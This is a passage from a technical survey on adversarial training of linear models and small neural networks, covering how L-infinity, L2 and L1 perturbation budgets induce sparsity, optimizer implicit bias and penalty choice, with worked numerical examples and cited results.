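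A small example has the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with targets 5.3, 0.7, −4.7 and −1.3. Least squares gives the weights (3, 0.3), and L-infinity training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives (2.5, 0). With the L-infinity weights, the residuals are 2.8, −1.8, −2.2 and 1.2. The attack adds 0.5 to each absolute value, so the $a_i$ sum to 10 and the threshold is 2. Feature 1 has an association of $3.3 - 2.3 + 2.7 - 1.7 = 2$, which equals the threshold, as it must for a nonzero weight. Feature 2 has an association of $3.3 + 2.3 - 2.7 - 1.7 = 1.2$. The adversary can reduce this to zero by moving feature 2 by 0.12 in each sample, which is within the budget of 0.2.

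Other budgets of 0.2 treat the same data differently:

| Norm that limits the perturbation | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| No adversary | (3, 0.3) |
| L-infinity | (2.5, 0) |
| L2 | (2.50, 0.25) |
| L1 | (2.5, 0.3) |

With an L2 budget and nonzero weights, the optimality condition is

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,x_{ij} = \varepsilon\,\frac{w_j}{\|w\|_2}\sum_i a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ now contains $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Each weight is proportional to its feature's association with the attacked residuals. It is zero only if that association is exactly zero, which rarely happens with real data. In the example, L2 training shrinks both weights by 17%.

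L1 training penalizes only the largest absolute weight, so it lowers the weight of feature 1 and leaves the other at 0.3. Every feature whose weight is below the maximum must have zero association with the attacked residuals, as in least squares. The penalty therefore caps the weights, and several often end up tied at the cap.

In logistic regression, the weight on feature $j$ can be zero when $|\sum_i p_i y_i x_{ij}| \le \varepsilon\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of sample $i$ under attack. If the model includes a constant term, the two classes have equal total $p_i$ at the optimum. The condition then means that the feature's $p$-weighted averages in the two classes differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, a gap that the adversary can close by moving each class by $\varepsilon$ towards the other.

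### Features that the adversary can make useless

In their 2008 paper on the lasso, Xu and colleagues explained sparsity through robustness, without using derivatives. Suppose one of the adversary's allowed perturbations makes feature $j$ useless. If the adversary always applies that perturbation to feature $j$ but can still attack the other features freely, the best fit gives feature $j$ zero weight. This fit remains optimal when the adversary can choose any allowed perturbation of feature $j$, because the extra choice does not affect the predictions of a fit that ignores the feature and cannot lower the worst-case loss of any other fit.

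In least squares, a feature is useless for improving the fit if its column is orthogonal to the targets and to the columns of all features in use. In the lasso's uncertainty set, the adversary can change each column by a vector of length at most $c$. Xu and colleagues therefore project the column of feature $j$ onto the space spanned by the targets and the columns in use. If the projection has length at most $c$, the adversary can subtract it and make the feature useless, so the feature gets zero weight. They state this for every solution, but they prove only that at least one solution gives the feature zero weight, and other solutions can tie with it. For example, if the only feature is a multiple of the target vector and has length exactly $c$, every weight between zero and the exact fit has the same worst-case error.

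Their argument requires that perturbing one feature does not reduce the budget for the others. It also applies to L-infinity adversarial training, because an L-infinity budget limits each feature of a sample separately. Under an L2 or L1 budget, an adversary that uses part of the budget on feature $j$ has less left for the other features, so being able to erase feature $j$ is not a reason for its weight to be zero.

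### How large the budget has to be

An irrelevant feature still has some association with the residuals by chance. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the feature has mean square 1. Near the true weights, the sum $\sum_i r_i x_{ij}$ typically has size $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, while $\sum_i |r_i|$ is about $0.8\,n\sigma$. The budget needed to erase the chance association is their ratio, about $1.25/\sqrt{n}$, which does not depend on the noise level. With $d$ irrelevant features, the largest chance association is greater by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{2\log d}$, so erasing all of them takes a budget of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$.

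The prediction-error bound that Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 requires a budget of this order, more than three times the budget needed to erase every feature's association with the noise vector $e$. The corresponding lasso bound requires $\lambda$ to exceed $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/n$, a threshold that doubles when the noise doubles. With these choices, both bounds guarantee a mean squared prediction error of order $\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ if the true weights have bounded L1 norm and the features are bounded. Neither bound restricts how the features may be correlated, and the lasso's rate cannot improve without such a restriction.

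The wheat results with the default budget support this scale, but they are little evidence that the method selects the right features, since nobody knows which genetic features matter for the trait. With many features, the minimum-L1-norm interpolator predicted new wheat lines better than the minimum-L2-norm interpolator, which is some indirect evidence that sparse weights suit this problem.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, obtain a faster rate by assuming that only $s$ of the true weights are nonzero. Their bound on the mean squared difference between fitted and true scores is of order

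$$\frac{s\log d}{n} .$$

Quadrupling the number of samples cuts this bound to a quarter, but only halves the leading term of the earlier one. The rate is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no method can guarantee a substantially faster rate for all weight vectors with $s$ nonzero entries. The lasso and the square-root lasso also achieve this rate.

The proof assumes Gaussian noise, more features than samples, and feature columns with an average square of at most 1. It also needs a restricted eigenvalue condition: for some $\gamma > 0$,

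$$\|Xv\|_2 \ge \gamma\sqrt{n}\,\|v\|_2$$

for every vector $v$ that has at least a quarter of its L1 norm on some set of $s$ features. In other words, no combination of features concentrated in this way may nearly cancel out. Two identical features violate the condition, because giving them weights of 1 and −1 yields $Xv = 0$.

The constants are too large for practical use. Xie and Huo set the budget to about $5.5\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$. With 252 samples and 16,000 standardized features, the size of the 2022 wheat experiment, the budget is about 1.07, which is more than the standard deviation of a feature. If the targets are centred and roughly Gaussian, training with this budget sets every weight to zero unless some feature has a correlation above about 0.85 with the target. The bound also contains a multiple of $\|w_0\|_2^2$, so it does not go to zero when the noise does.

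### The probability of an exact zero

A small prediction error does not guarantee that the right weights are zero. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, study the estimated weights as the number of samples $n$ grows and the number of features stays fixed. Their results cover linear and logistic regression, among other models, if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others and the true weights are not all zero. With a budget of $\varepsilon = \eta/\sqrt{n}$, if a weight's true value is zero, the limiting distribution of its estimate can have a positive probability at exactly zero.

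In linear regression with Gaussian noise and uncorrelated features of average square 1, the zero condition implies that an irrelevant feature has zero weight when a standard normal variable has absolute value at most $0.8\eta$. This happens with probability 58%, 89% and 98% for $\eta$ = 1, 2 and 3. The same budget shrinks every relevant weight by about $0.8\,\eta\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a larger $\eta$ removes more irrelevant features but increases the bias.

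For perturbations bounded in an Lp norm with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the limiting distribution at this budget is normal with a shifted mean, so an exact zero has probability zero. An exact zero also has probability zero under L-infinity budgets that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, because their effect disappears in the limit.

Xie and Huo conclude that recovering sparsity requires a budget of exactly the order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This requirement is too strict when the features are uncorrelated. A budget that shrinks more slowly than this eventually exceeds the chance association by any factor, so irrelevant weights are zero with probability approaching one, but the bias in the relevant weights also shrinks more slowly. With correlated features, a larger budget may not help, because shrinking the relevant weights leaves an error that irrelevant features can partly explain.

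Their adaptive adversarial training avoids this trade-off by giving each feature its own perturbation budget. It first fits the model without an adversary, then uses the estimated weights to scale the perturbations, so that features with smaller estimates get larger perturbations. Suppose the budget for feature $j$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the absolute value of its first estimate, with $\varepsilon = \eta/n^\gamma$. A relevant feature has a first estimate near its true weight, so its budget is of order $n^{-\gamma}$, which is negligible compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $\gamma > 1/2$. An irrelevant feature has a first estimate of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its budget is of order $n^{1/2-\gamma}$, which is far above $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $\gamma < 1$.

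For $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, the method therefore selects the correct features with probability approaching one, and its estimates are asymptotically unbiased. In experiments with linear and logistic regression, it recovered sparsity better and estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary L-infinity training. However, the first step needs a unique unregularized fit, which does not exist when there are more features than samples.

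### Duplicated features and rotated axes

Sparse solutions can change abruptly when a single sample is removed. Suppose 99 samples have input (1, 1) and target 2, and one last sample has input (0, 1) and target 0. The lasso puts all the weight on feature 1, because any weight on feature 2 would cause an error on the last sample without reducing the norm. Without that sample, the two features are identical, so putting all the weight on feature 2 is also optimal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lasso's prediction for the input (0, 1) can therefore jump from 0 to 1.95. Ridge regression with the same $\lambda$ splits the weight almost evenly in both cases, so its prediction only moves from 0.90 to 0.95.

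Xu and colleagues use duplicated features to prove that the lasso lacks uniform stability. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one training sample changes the loss at every possible test point by at most a small amount. For ridge regression, this amount shrinks like $1/n$. For the lasso, it does not shrink as $n$ grows, and it can be as large as the worst error the lasso can make on a test point with target zero when trained with only one copy of each feature. They also cite a companion result that extends this conflict between sparsity and stability to other algorithms that favour sparse solutions.

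The construction also works for L-infinity adversarial training. Moving weight from the second copy of a feature to the first never raises the L1 norm, leaves the other residuals unchanged and removes the error on the odd sample. With a budget of 0.1, the prediction in the example can jump from 0 to 2. So a model can withstand perturbations of its inputs and still depend heavily on one training sample. This is consistent with the faster statistical rate because the restricted eigenvalue condition excludes duplicated features.

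Sparsity also depends on the coordinate system. The set of perturbations with L-infinity norm at most $\varepsilon$ is a cube with sides parallel to the feature axes, so rotating the axes changes which perturbations it contains. Suppose the two features in the four-sample example are replaced with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. L-infinity training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ then gives the weights (1.81, 1.38), which correspond to (2.25, 0.30) in the original coordinates. The feature that training dropped before now has a nonzero weight. L2 training gives the same predictions in both coordinate systems. Rescaling a feature can also affect sparsity, because it changes how much of the feature's variation a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cancel.

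An L-infinity budget is therefore a reasonable way to select features only when the individual features are meaningful, as genetic markers may be. In images, a pattern that involves few pixels can involve many frequencies, and vice versa, so whether it counts as sparse depends on whether the image is described by pixels or by frequencies.

### Input gradients of neural networks

The gradient of a linear model's score with respect to the input is the weight vector, so it is the same for every input. A neural network's gradient varies between inputs, and researchers often display it as a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels with the strongest influence on the output. Several groups had observed that adversarial training makes these maps sparser. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau et al., 2026) connects this observation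 to the dual norm.

They study binary classification with networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Their objective combines the ordinary loss, weight decay, and the average amount by which an adversary can push the output towards the wrong label. For a linear model, the last term is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The objective is the same as that of adversarial training if the loss is the absolute error and the outputs stay between 0 and 1, but not for most other losses.

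The theorem lets the numbers of samples and hidden units grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at the same rate. For example, there may be as many hidden units as samples, with both penalties equal to $n^{-1/3}$. Along a subsequence, the trained networks then converge to a function $f$ that minimizes the expected loss without an adversary. Among all such functions, it has the smallest value of

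$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \;+\; \alpha \times \text{complexity of } f ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. For a linear function, this reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, a relative of the elastic net.

This selection matters only if several functions attain the minimum expected loss. Lunk and colleagues illustrate it with two-dimensional data in which both labels are equally likely throughout a central square, so the data do not determine the classifier there. Inside the square, the decision boundary ran parallel to the axes after L-infinity training and roughly diagonally after L2 training. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the expected loss has at most one minimizer if both labels can occur at every input. The theorem then predicts the same limit as training without an adversary, so any sparsity must come from the budget being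 positive.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, do use positive budgets. They trained ResNet18 networks, much deeper than the theorem allows, with several L-infinity budgets and five random seeds each. Even a small budget, which left accuracy on clean images about the same, clearly lowered the average L1 norm of the input gradients and increased the share of entries below fixed thresholds. Smaller gradients alone would produce both effects. The increase in Hoyer sparsity is more convincing, because this measure depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm and so is unaffected by overall scale. Lunk and colleagues found no such increase from L2 training or from weight decay, as the dual-norm explanation predicts.

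Sparse networks are not generally more robust. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, find that networks become easier to attack when a few neurons or a few singular values dominate each layer. Such networks are compressible because one can delete the other neurons or approximate the layer with a low-rank matrix while losing little accuracy.

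The two findings are compatible because robustness depends on the size of the relevant norm, and zeros can accompany a small norm or a large one. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can amplify an L-infinity perturbation by at most the largest L1 norm of any row of $W$, where each row holds the weights of one neuron. Consider three 4-by-4 matrices with the same Frobenius norm, 2:

| Weight matrix | Nonzero entries | Largest L1 norm of a row |
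|---|---|---|
| A single 1 in each row | 4 | 1 |
| One row of four 1s, other rows zero | 4 | 4 |
| One row (2, 0, 0, 0), other rows zero | 1 | 2 |

Concentrating the weights in one neuron raises the amplification from 1 to 4. Making that neuron's weights sparse then lowers it to 2. The bound that Barsbey and colleagues derive likewise grows when fewer neurons dominate and falls when each neuron uses fewer inputs.

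In their experiments on CIFAR-10, they made neurons more compressible with a group lasso, which penalizes the norm of each neuron's weights and so removes whole neurons. Accuracy under attack fell as compressibility rose, both in fully connected networks and in ResNet18. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack overall, but it still fell as compressibility rose. The more compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images. Increasing the scale of the weights without concentrating them made the networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

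These comparisons hold the overall size of the weights fixed or use a penalty that doesn't depend on it. An ordinary group lasso also shrinks the weights, which counteracts the loss of robustness from concentration. Barsbey and colleagues found that strengthening this penalty eventually reduced robustness, as the effect of concentration outweighed that of shrinkage.

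## How the optimizer and an added penalty change the result

The adversarial loss does not always determine the weights of a linear classifier. If some weights classify every training sample correctly under every allowed perturbation, scaling them up drives the logistic loss towards zero. Only the direction of the weights affects the predicted labels, and usually many directions send the loss to zero. The optimizer determines which of these directions the weights approach during training.

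Suppose the sample (2, 1) has the label +1, (−2, −1) has the label −1, and the adversary has an L-infinity budget of 0.5. The weights (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) give both samples margins of 2, 2.5 and 3, respectively, which the adversary can lower by 0.5, 0.75 and 1. All three classifiers still label both samples correctly under attack, so the loss tends to zero as the weights grow in any of these directions.

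### Budgets below and above the limit

Let $\gamma$ be the budget up to which some linear classifier can protect every training sample:

$$\gamma = \max_{w \neq 0} \, \min_i \, \frac{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|_*} .$$

In the example, the weights (1, 0) attain $\gamma = 2$. The data are linearly separable exactly when $\gamma$ is positive. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the adversarial loss has no finite minimizer for budgets below $\gamma$. For budgets above $\gamma$, it has a finite minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the dual norm.

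They use the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which is close to the logistic loss when margins are large. With this loss the attack factors out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_*} = e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_*} L(w),$$

where $L(w)$ is the loss without an adversary. Taking logarithms does not move the minimizer, so adversarial training minimizes $\log L(w) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Comparing slopes gives the matching penalty on the ordinary loss, $\lambda = \varepsilon L(\hat w)$, where $\hat w$ is the solution. Above $\gamma$, the loss therefore settles the answer and the optimizer only has to find it.

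### Gradient descent with and without an adversary

Li and colleagues prove that, for L2 budgets below $\gamma$, the weights found by gradient descent in adversarial training converge in direction to the classifier whose boundary is farthest, in L2 distance, from the nearest training sample. Ordinary training has the same limit, so the adversary changes only the speed of convergence. After $T$ steps, the error in the direction is of order $1/\log T$ in ordinary training and of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, in adversarial training with a well-chosen budget. By these bounds, halving the error takes about four times as many steps with the adversary, and roughly the square of the original number without it.

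The speed-up occurs because the weights grow faster. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the limiting direction stays bounded, so the directional error shrinks as the vector gets longer. In ordinary training, the exponential loss and its gradient soon become tiny, and the length grows only like $\log T$. The adversary keeps the attacked margins small, at about $(\gamma - \varepsilon)\|w\|_2$ for the closest samples, so the steps stay large for longer.

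This requires a budget just below $\gamma$, and longer runs need a budget closer to $\gamma$, which is usually unknown before training. The adversary may also be unnecessary, since Li and colleagues note that normalized gradient descent, which rescales the steps so that they don't shrink with the gradient, converges at a similar rate on unperturbed data.

In an experiment with four points in the plane, a budget of $0.95\gamma$, and 25,000 steps, the loss on unperturbed samples fell much faster with adversarial training than with ordinary training, even though ordinary training used a step size ten times as large. There was a similar speed-up in networks with one hidden layer trained to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, but it shrank as the hidden layer got wider.

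For other perturbation norms, gradient descent approaches the direction of the weights that solve

$$\min_w \|w\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_* \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i.$$

The guaranteed rate here is just of order $(\log n)/\log T$, so the proof establishes the large speed-up only for L2 perturbations. The dual norm appears in the constraint that the classifier must withstand the attack, but gradient descent still minimizes the L2 norm. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget and gradient descent therefore favors robust classifiers whose weights have a small L2 norm rather than a small L1 norm.

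Li and colleagues also rewrite the problem as minimizing $\|w\|_2 + \eta\|w\|_*$ over weights that give every unperturbed sample a margin of at least 1. $\eta$ grows with the budget $\varepsilon$, so the dual norm gets more weight as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$.

### Other update rules

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to steepest descent in any Lp norm, a family that includes gradient, sign and single-coordinate steps. If the budget is below $\gamma$, the weights converge in direction to those that have the smallest norm, measured in the optimizer's norm, while classifying every perturbed training sample correctly with margin 1. The proof covers the exponential loss with infinitesimally small steps, which avoid technical problems at the corners of the dual norm.

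For the two samples above and an L-infinity adversary, the theorem gives the following directions, scaled so that the first weight is 1.

| Update rule | Norm it minimizes | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | L1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient descent | L2 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.33) | (1, 0) |
| Sign descent | L-infinity | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

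At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has size 2 after coordinate descent, 1.75 after gradient descent and 1.5 after sign descent. All three exceed the required 0.5. Once the budget exceeds 1, the adversary can erase the second feature, and every update rule gives it zero weight. Tsilivis and colleagues show more generally that the solutions coincide when the budget reaches $\gamma$, so the choice of optimizer matters most at budgets well below $\gamma$.

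### Changing only the parameterization

The same optimizer can also produce different weights if we write the model differently. A diagonal linear network computes the score $w \cdot x$ with

$$w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2 ,$$

and trains the numbers $u_j$ and $v_j$ instead of $w_j$. It can represent exactly the same linear functions as before. However, gradient descent now leads towards a small value of $\sum_j (u_j^2 + v_j^2)$. The cheapest way to produce a given $w_j$ is to set one of the two numbers to $\sqrt{|w_j|}$ and the other to zero, at a cost of $|w_j|$. The sum is then $\|w\|_1$, so a small L2 norm of the parameters means a small L1 norm of the weights.

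The training steps show the same effect. The derivative with respect to $u_j$ is $2u_j$ times the derivative with respect to $w_j$, so weights that are already large grow faster than small ones. In the two-sample example, the minimum-L1 solution has direction (1, 0) at every budget, whereas gradient descent on $w$ reaches that direction only at $\varepsilon = 1$. Tsilivis and colleagues prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but they expect that global optimality can be proved.

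Neural networks involve many such choices at once, and theory does not predict which one suits a given attack. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on small subsets of handwritten 2s and 7s. Without an adversary, the two methods gave similar test accuracy. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, networks trained with either method classified all perturbed training images correctly, but those trained with sign descent were 4.11 percentage points more accurate on perturbed test images, averaged over three random seeds. Sign descent also avoided robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images falls late in training while accuracy on perturbed training images still rises.

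In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better instead, and its advantage grew with larger budgets and fewer training images. These experiments support the claim that the optimizer matters more under attack, but not the idea of choosing it by the dual norm of the perturbation. In a linear model, sign descent minimizes the L-infinity norm of the weights, which is a poor match for L-infinity attacks, yet it did better than gradient descent in the fully connected networks. Tsilivis and colleagues chose sign descent because it was easier to train with than other alternatives to gradient descent.

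### Robustness from ordinary training

Training on unperturbed data is enough to make a linear classifier maximally robust if the data is separable and the optimizer's norm is the dual of the perturbation norm. Faghri and colleagues call a classifier maximally robust if it correctly classifies all training samples under the largest possible budget, which for linear models is $\gamma$. On separable data this is, up to scaling, the classifier with the smallest dual norm among those that give every sample a margin of at least 1. Steepest descent without an adversary converges in direction to such a classifier. Coordinate descent therefore gives maximal robustness to L-infinity perturbations, gradient descent to L2 perturbations, and sign descent to L1 perturbations.

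In the first row of the table, for example, coordinate descent returns (1, 0) without an adversary ($\varepsilon = 0$). Tsilivis and colleagues used this method to compute $\gamma$ for their simulated datasets.

Faghri and colleagues point out that this approach needs no perturbation budget and does not reduce accuracy on the training data. Adversarial training with too large a budget can give lower accuracy and robustness on those data. Because it averages the loss over samples, it may misclassify one sample to get larger margins on the others. However, the guarantee applies only to the training samples and in the limit of infinitely many steps, which ordinary gradient descent approaches very slowly. Maximal robustness on the training data also does not ensure a low error on new, perturbed inputs.

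Faghri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to linear convolutional networks, which pass the input through one or more convolutions and then a linear layer. These networks still compute a linear function of the input, but gradient descent now leads to weights with few large Fourier coefficients, the amplitudes of the waves that add up to the weight vector. Such models resist perturbations that change each frequency by up to a fixed amount. The L1 and L-infinity norms are again dual, but here they apply to frequencies instead of individual features. Faghri and colleagues also used the L-infinity norm of the Fourier coefficients to build an attack with adjustable frequencies, which found both low- and high-frequency perturbations that fool adversarially trained image classifiers.

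### Stochastic gradient descent in regression

For regression with an L2 budget and Gaussian inputs, the expected adversarial loss has a single minimizer, so the choice of optimizer cannot determine which minimizer is reached. The optimizer's path to it still differs from its path in ordinary least squares. In *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent that, at every step, draws a new sample, computes the worst perturbation exactly and updates the weights.

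The average step follows from the Gaussian formula for the adversarial loss. Let $\sigma$ be the root mean square residual, $\kappa = \|w\|_2/\sigma$ and $c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Half the adversarial loss then has the gradient

$$(1 + c\,\varepsilon\kappa)\,\nabla\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \;+\; \Big(\varepsilon^2 + \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big) w .$$

This is a step of ridge regression with the learning rate multiplied by $1 + c\,\varepsilon\kappa$ and with the penalty

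$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + c\,\varepsilon/\kappa}{1 + c\,\varepsilon\kappa} .$$

The effective penalty and learning rate both depend on $\kappa$, the size of the weights relative to the current error. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the penalty is about 4.1 at $\kappa = 0.1$, 0.46 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.06 at $\kappa = 10$, while the learning rate is 1.04, 1.4 and 5 times its nominal value. A run that starts with small weights and a large error therefore has a large penalty at first, which shrinks as the fit improves.

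Sabelli compares this process with stochastic gradient descent on ridge regression that uses the same changing learning rate and penalty. When the number of features is large, the two processes' errors and weight norms differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ over a fixed training period. If $\kappa$ converges to a limit, which the result does not guarantee, the adversarially trained weights converge to the ridge solution with the corresponding $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$.

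The learning rate needs more care in adversarial training than in ordinary least squares. In ordinary least squares with noiseless targets, the true weights fit every sample exactly, so each sample's gradient vanishes there and a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to them. Under attack, even a perfect fit leaves an absolute residual of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ on every sample. Updates on individual samples therefore keep moving the weights away from the minimizer, and Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards it.

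### Which penalty to add

Practitioners can also choose the norm openly, by adding a penalty to the adversarial loss or capping a norm of the weights. The dual norm is the obvious candidate, and a bound on the error for new data gives a reason for it. Suppose training considers only weights with Lr norm at most $W$, and let Lq be the dual of the perturbation norm. The bound limits the gap between training and test loss under attack, and the adversary contributes a term proportional to

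$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt{n}} \, \max\big(d^{\,1/q - 1/r},\, 1\big) .$$

For L-infinity perturbations, $q = 1$, so the last factor is 1 with an L1 cap and $\sqrt{d}$ with an L2 cap. The $\sqrt{d}$ appears because weights with L2 norm $W$ can have an L1 norm as large as $\sqrt{d}\,W$, and the adversary's maximum effect on the model's output is proportional to the L1 norm.

Earlier analyses recommended the dual norm for this reason, but Tsilivis and colleagues object that $W$ also depends on the norm. The cap has to be loose enough to admit good weights, and how loose depends on what good weights look like. They assume that true weights $w_0$ determine the labels and that no allowed perturbation changes them. The bounds, leaving out constants, a shared factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a shared confidence term, are then

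$$\text{L1:}\;\; \|x\|_\infty\|w_0\|_1\sqrt{\log d} + \varepsilon\|w_0\|_1, \qquad \text{L2:}\;\; \|x\|_2\|w_0\|_2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|w_0\|_2 ,$$

where each norm of $x$ is the largest over the training inputs. The table evaluates them when the nonzero entries are all of order 1 and a sparse vector has $k$ of them.

| True weights | Inputs | L1 bound | L2 bound | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
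| Dense | Dense | $d\sqrt{\log d} + \varepsilon d$ | $d + \varepsilon d$ | L2 slightly; similar at large $\varepsilon$ |
| Sparse | Dense | $k\sqrt{\log d} + \varepsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd} + \varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ | L1, if $k$ is small |
| Dense | Sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d} + \varepsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd} + \varepsilon d$ | L2 |
| Sparse | Sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d} + \varepsilon k$ | $k + \varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ | Similar at $\varepsilon = 0$; L1 at larger $\varepsilon$ |

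With dense weights and sparse inputs, L1 regularization is the worse choice, even against an L-infinity attack. Dense weights have an L1 norm of about $\sqrt{d}$ times their L2 norm, so capping the L1 norm makes the $\varepsilon$ term no smaller than capping the L2 norm does. The L2 bound is also tighter because sparse inputs have a small L2 norm. When both weights and inputs are sparse, the difference comes from the $\varepsilon$ term, which is $100\varepsilon$ under L1 and $1000\varepsilon$ under L2 for $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$.

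Tsilivis and colleagues ran simulations with L-infinity attacks because a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. They used coordinate descent to obtain weights with a small L1 norm and gradient descent to obtain weights with a small L2 norm, then measured how far accuracy under attack dropped from training to test data. With four nonzero true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent had the smaller drop even without an adversary, and its advantage grew at an attack budget of $\gamma/4$. With dense true weights and very sparse inputs, it did not outperform gradient descent, even under attack. Both results agree with the bounds.

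In the dense, dense case, the two methods performed alike without an adversary. Under attack and with few training samples, however, performance dropped by over 20 percentage points less with coordinate descent than with the other method, although the bounds had predicted roughly equal performance. Diagonal linear networks trained by gradient descent shared this advantage.

### Exact errors for Gaussian data

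In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) replace the bounds with exact errors for independent Gaussian features of variance 1. They let the number of samples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow at a fixed ratio, and add the penalty $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|^r$ to the adversarial loss. The limiting error under attack consists of the clean error and the boundary error. The clean error depends on the angle between the trained and true weights and on any label noise. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until the adversary perturbs them.

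The boundary error depends on the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. For a Gaussian input, the score has standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and an L-infinity adversary can shift it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The adversary can therefore flip the prediction when the score is within $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ standard deviations of zero. For dense weights the ratio is of order $\sqrt{d}$, so as $d$ grows, an adversary with a fixed $\varepsilon$ would be able to flip nearly every prediction. The formulas therefore measure $\varepsilon$ in units of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

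Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties of order 1 (L1), 2 and 3 at a budget of 0.2 in these units, using the best $\lambda$ for each. They checked the formulas against simulations with 1,000 features and ten random seeds. When samples were scarce, the L1 penalty gave the lowest error under attack, entirely because of its lower boundary error. As $n/d$ goes to zero, the boundary error vanishes for the L1 penalty but not for the other two.

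Sparsity explains this, because an L1-penalized fit needs at most $n$ nonzero weights, which limits its ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ to at most $\sqrt{n}$. With 50 samples and 1,000 features, a budget of 0.2 can then flip at most 3.6% of predictions, compared with about 13% for dense, Gaussian-distributed weights. The advantage has limited practical value with so few samples per feature, because every penalty's clean error approaches the 50% of random guessing.

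Over a wider range of settings, the L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty when the budget was large and samples were scarce. Vilucchio and colleagues also studied perturbations of size $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta}$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ gives some directions more weight than others, so the adversary can move less far in them. The squared dual norm, $w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w$, performed best among the penalties they compared, and its advantage grew with the budget.

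They then varied the order $r$ of the penalty continuously under L-infinity attacks, with as many samples as features. The best order was 2 without an adversary and moved smoothly to 1 as the attack budget grew. On these data, the L2 penalty gives lower clean error, but the L1 penalty leaves fewer inputs near the boundary, which matters more as the budget grows. At intermediate budgets, an order strictly between 1 and 2 gave a lower error under attack than either L1 or L2.

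## What robustness in one norm costs in another

The dual-norm bound holds for any weights, however they were trained. We can therefore see how a model trained against one kind of perturbation fares against another just by comparing different norms of its weight vector.

### Equal budgets and budgets in use

For every vector,

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \|v\|_2 \le \|v\|_1 ,$$

so a perturbation with L1 norm at most $\varepsilon$ also has L2 and L-infinity norms of at most $\varepsilon$. Call the set of perturbations within a budget a ball. At equal budgets, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L-infinity ball. A model that withstands the L-infinity adversary therefore withstands the other two as well.

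In the opposite direction, the number of features matters. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, use the general inequality

$$\|v\|_p \le d^{\,1/p - 1/q}\,\|v\|_q \qquad \text{for } p < q ,$$

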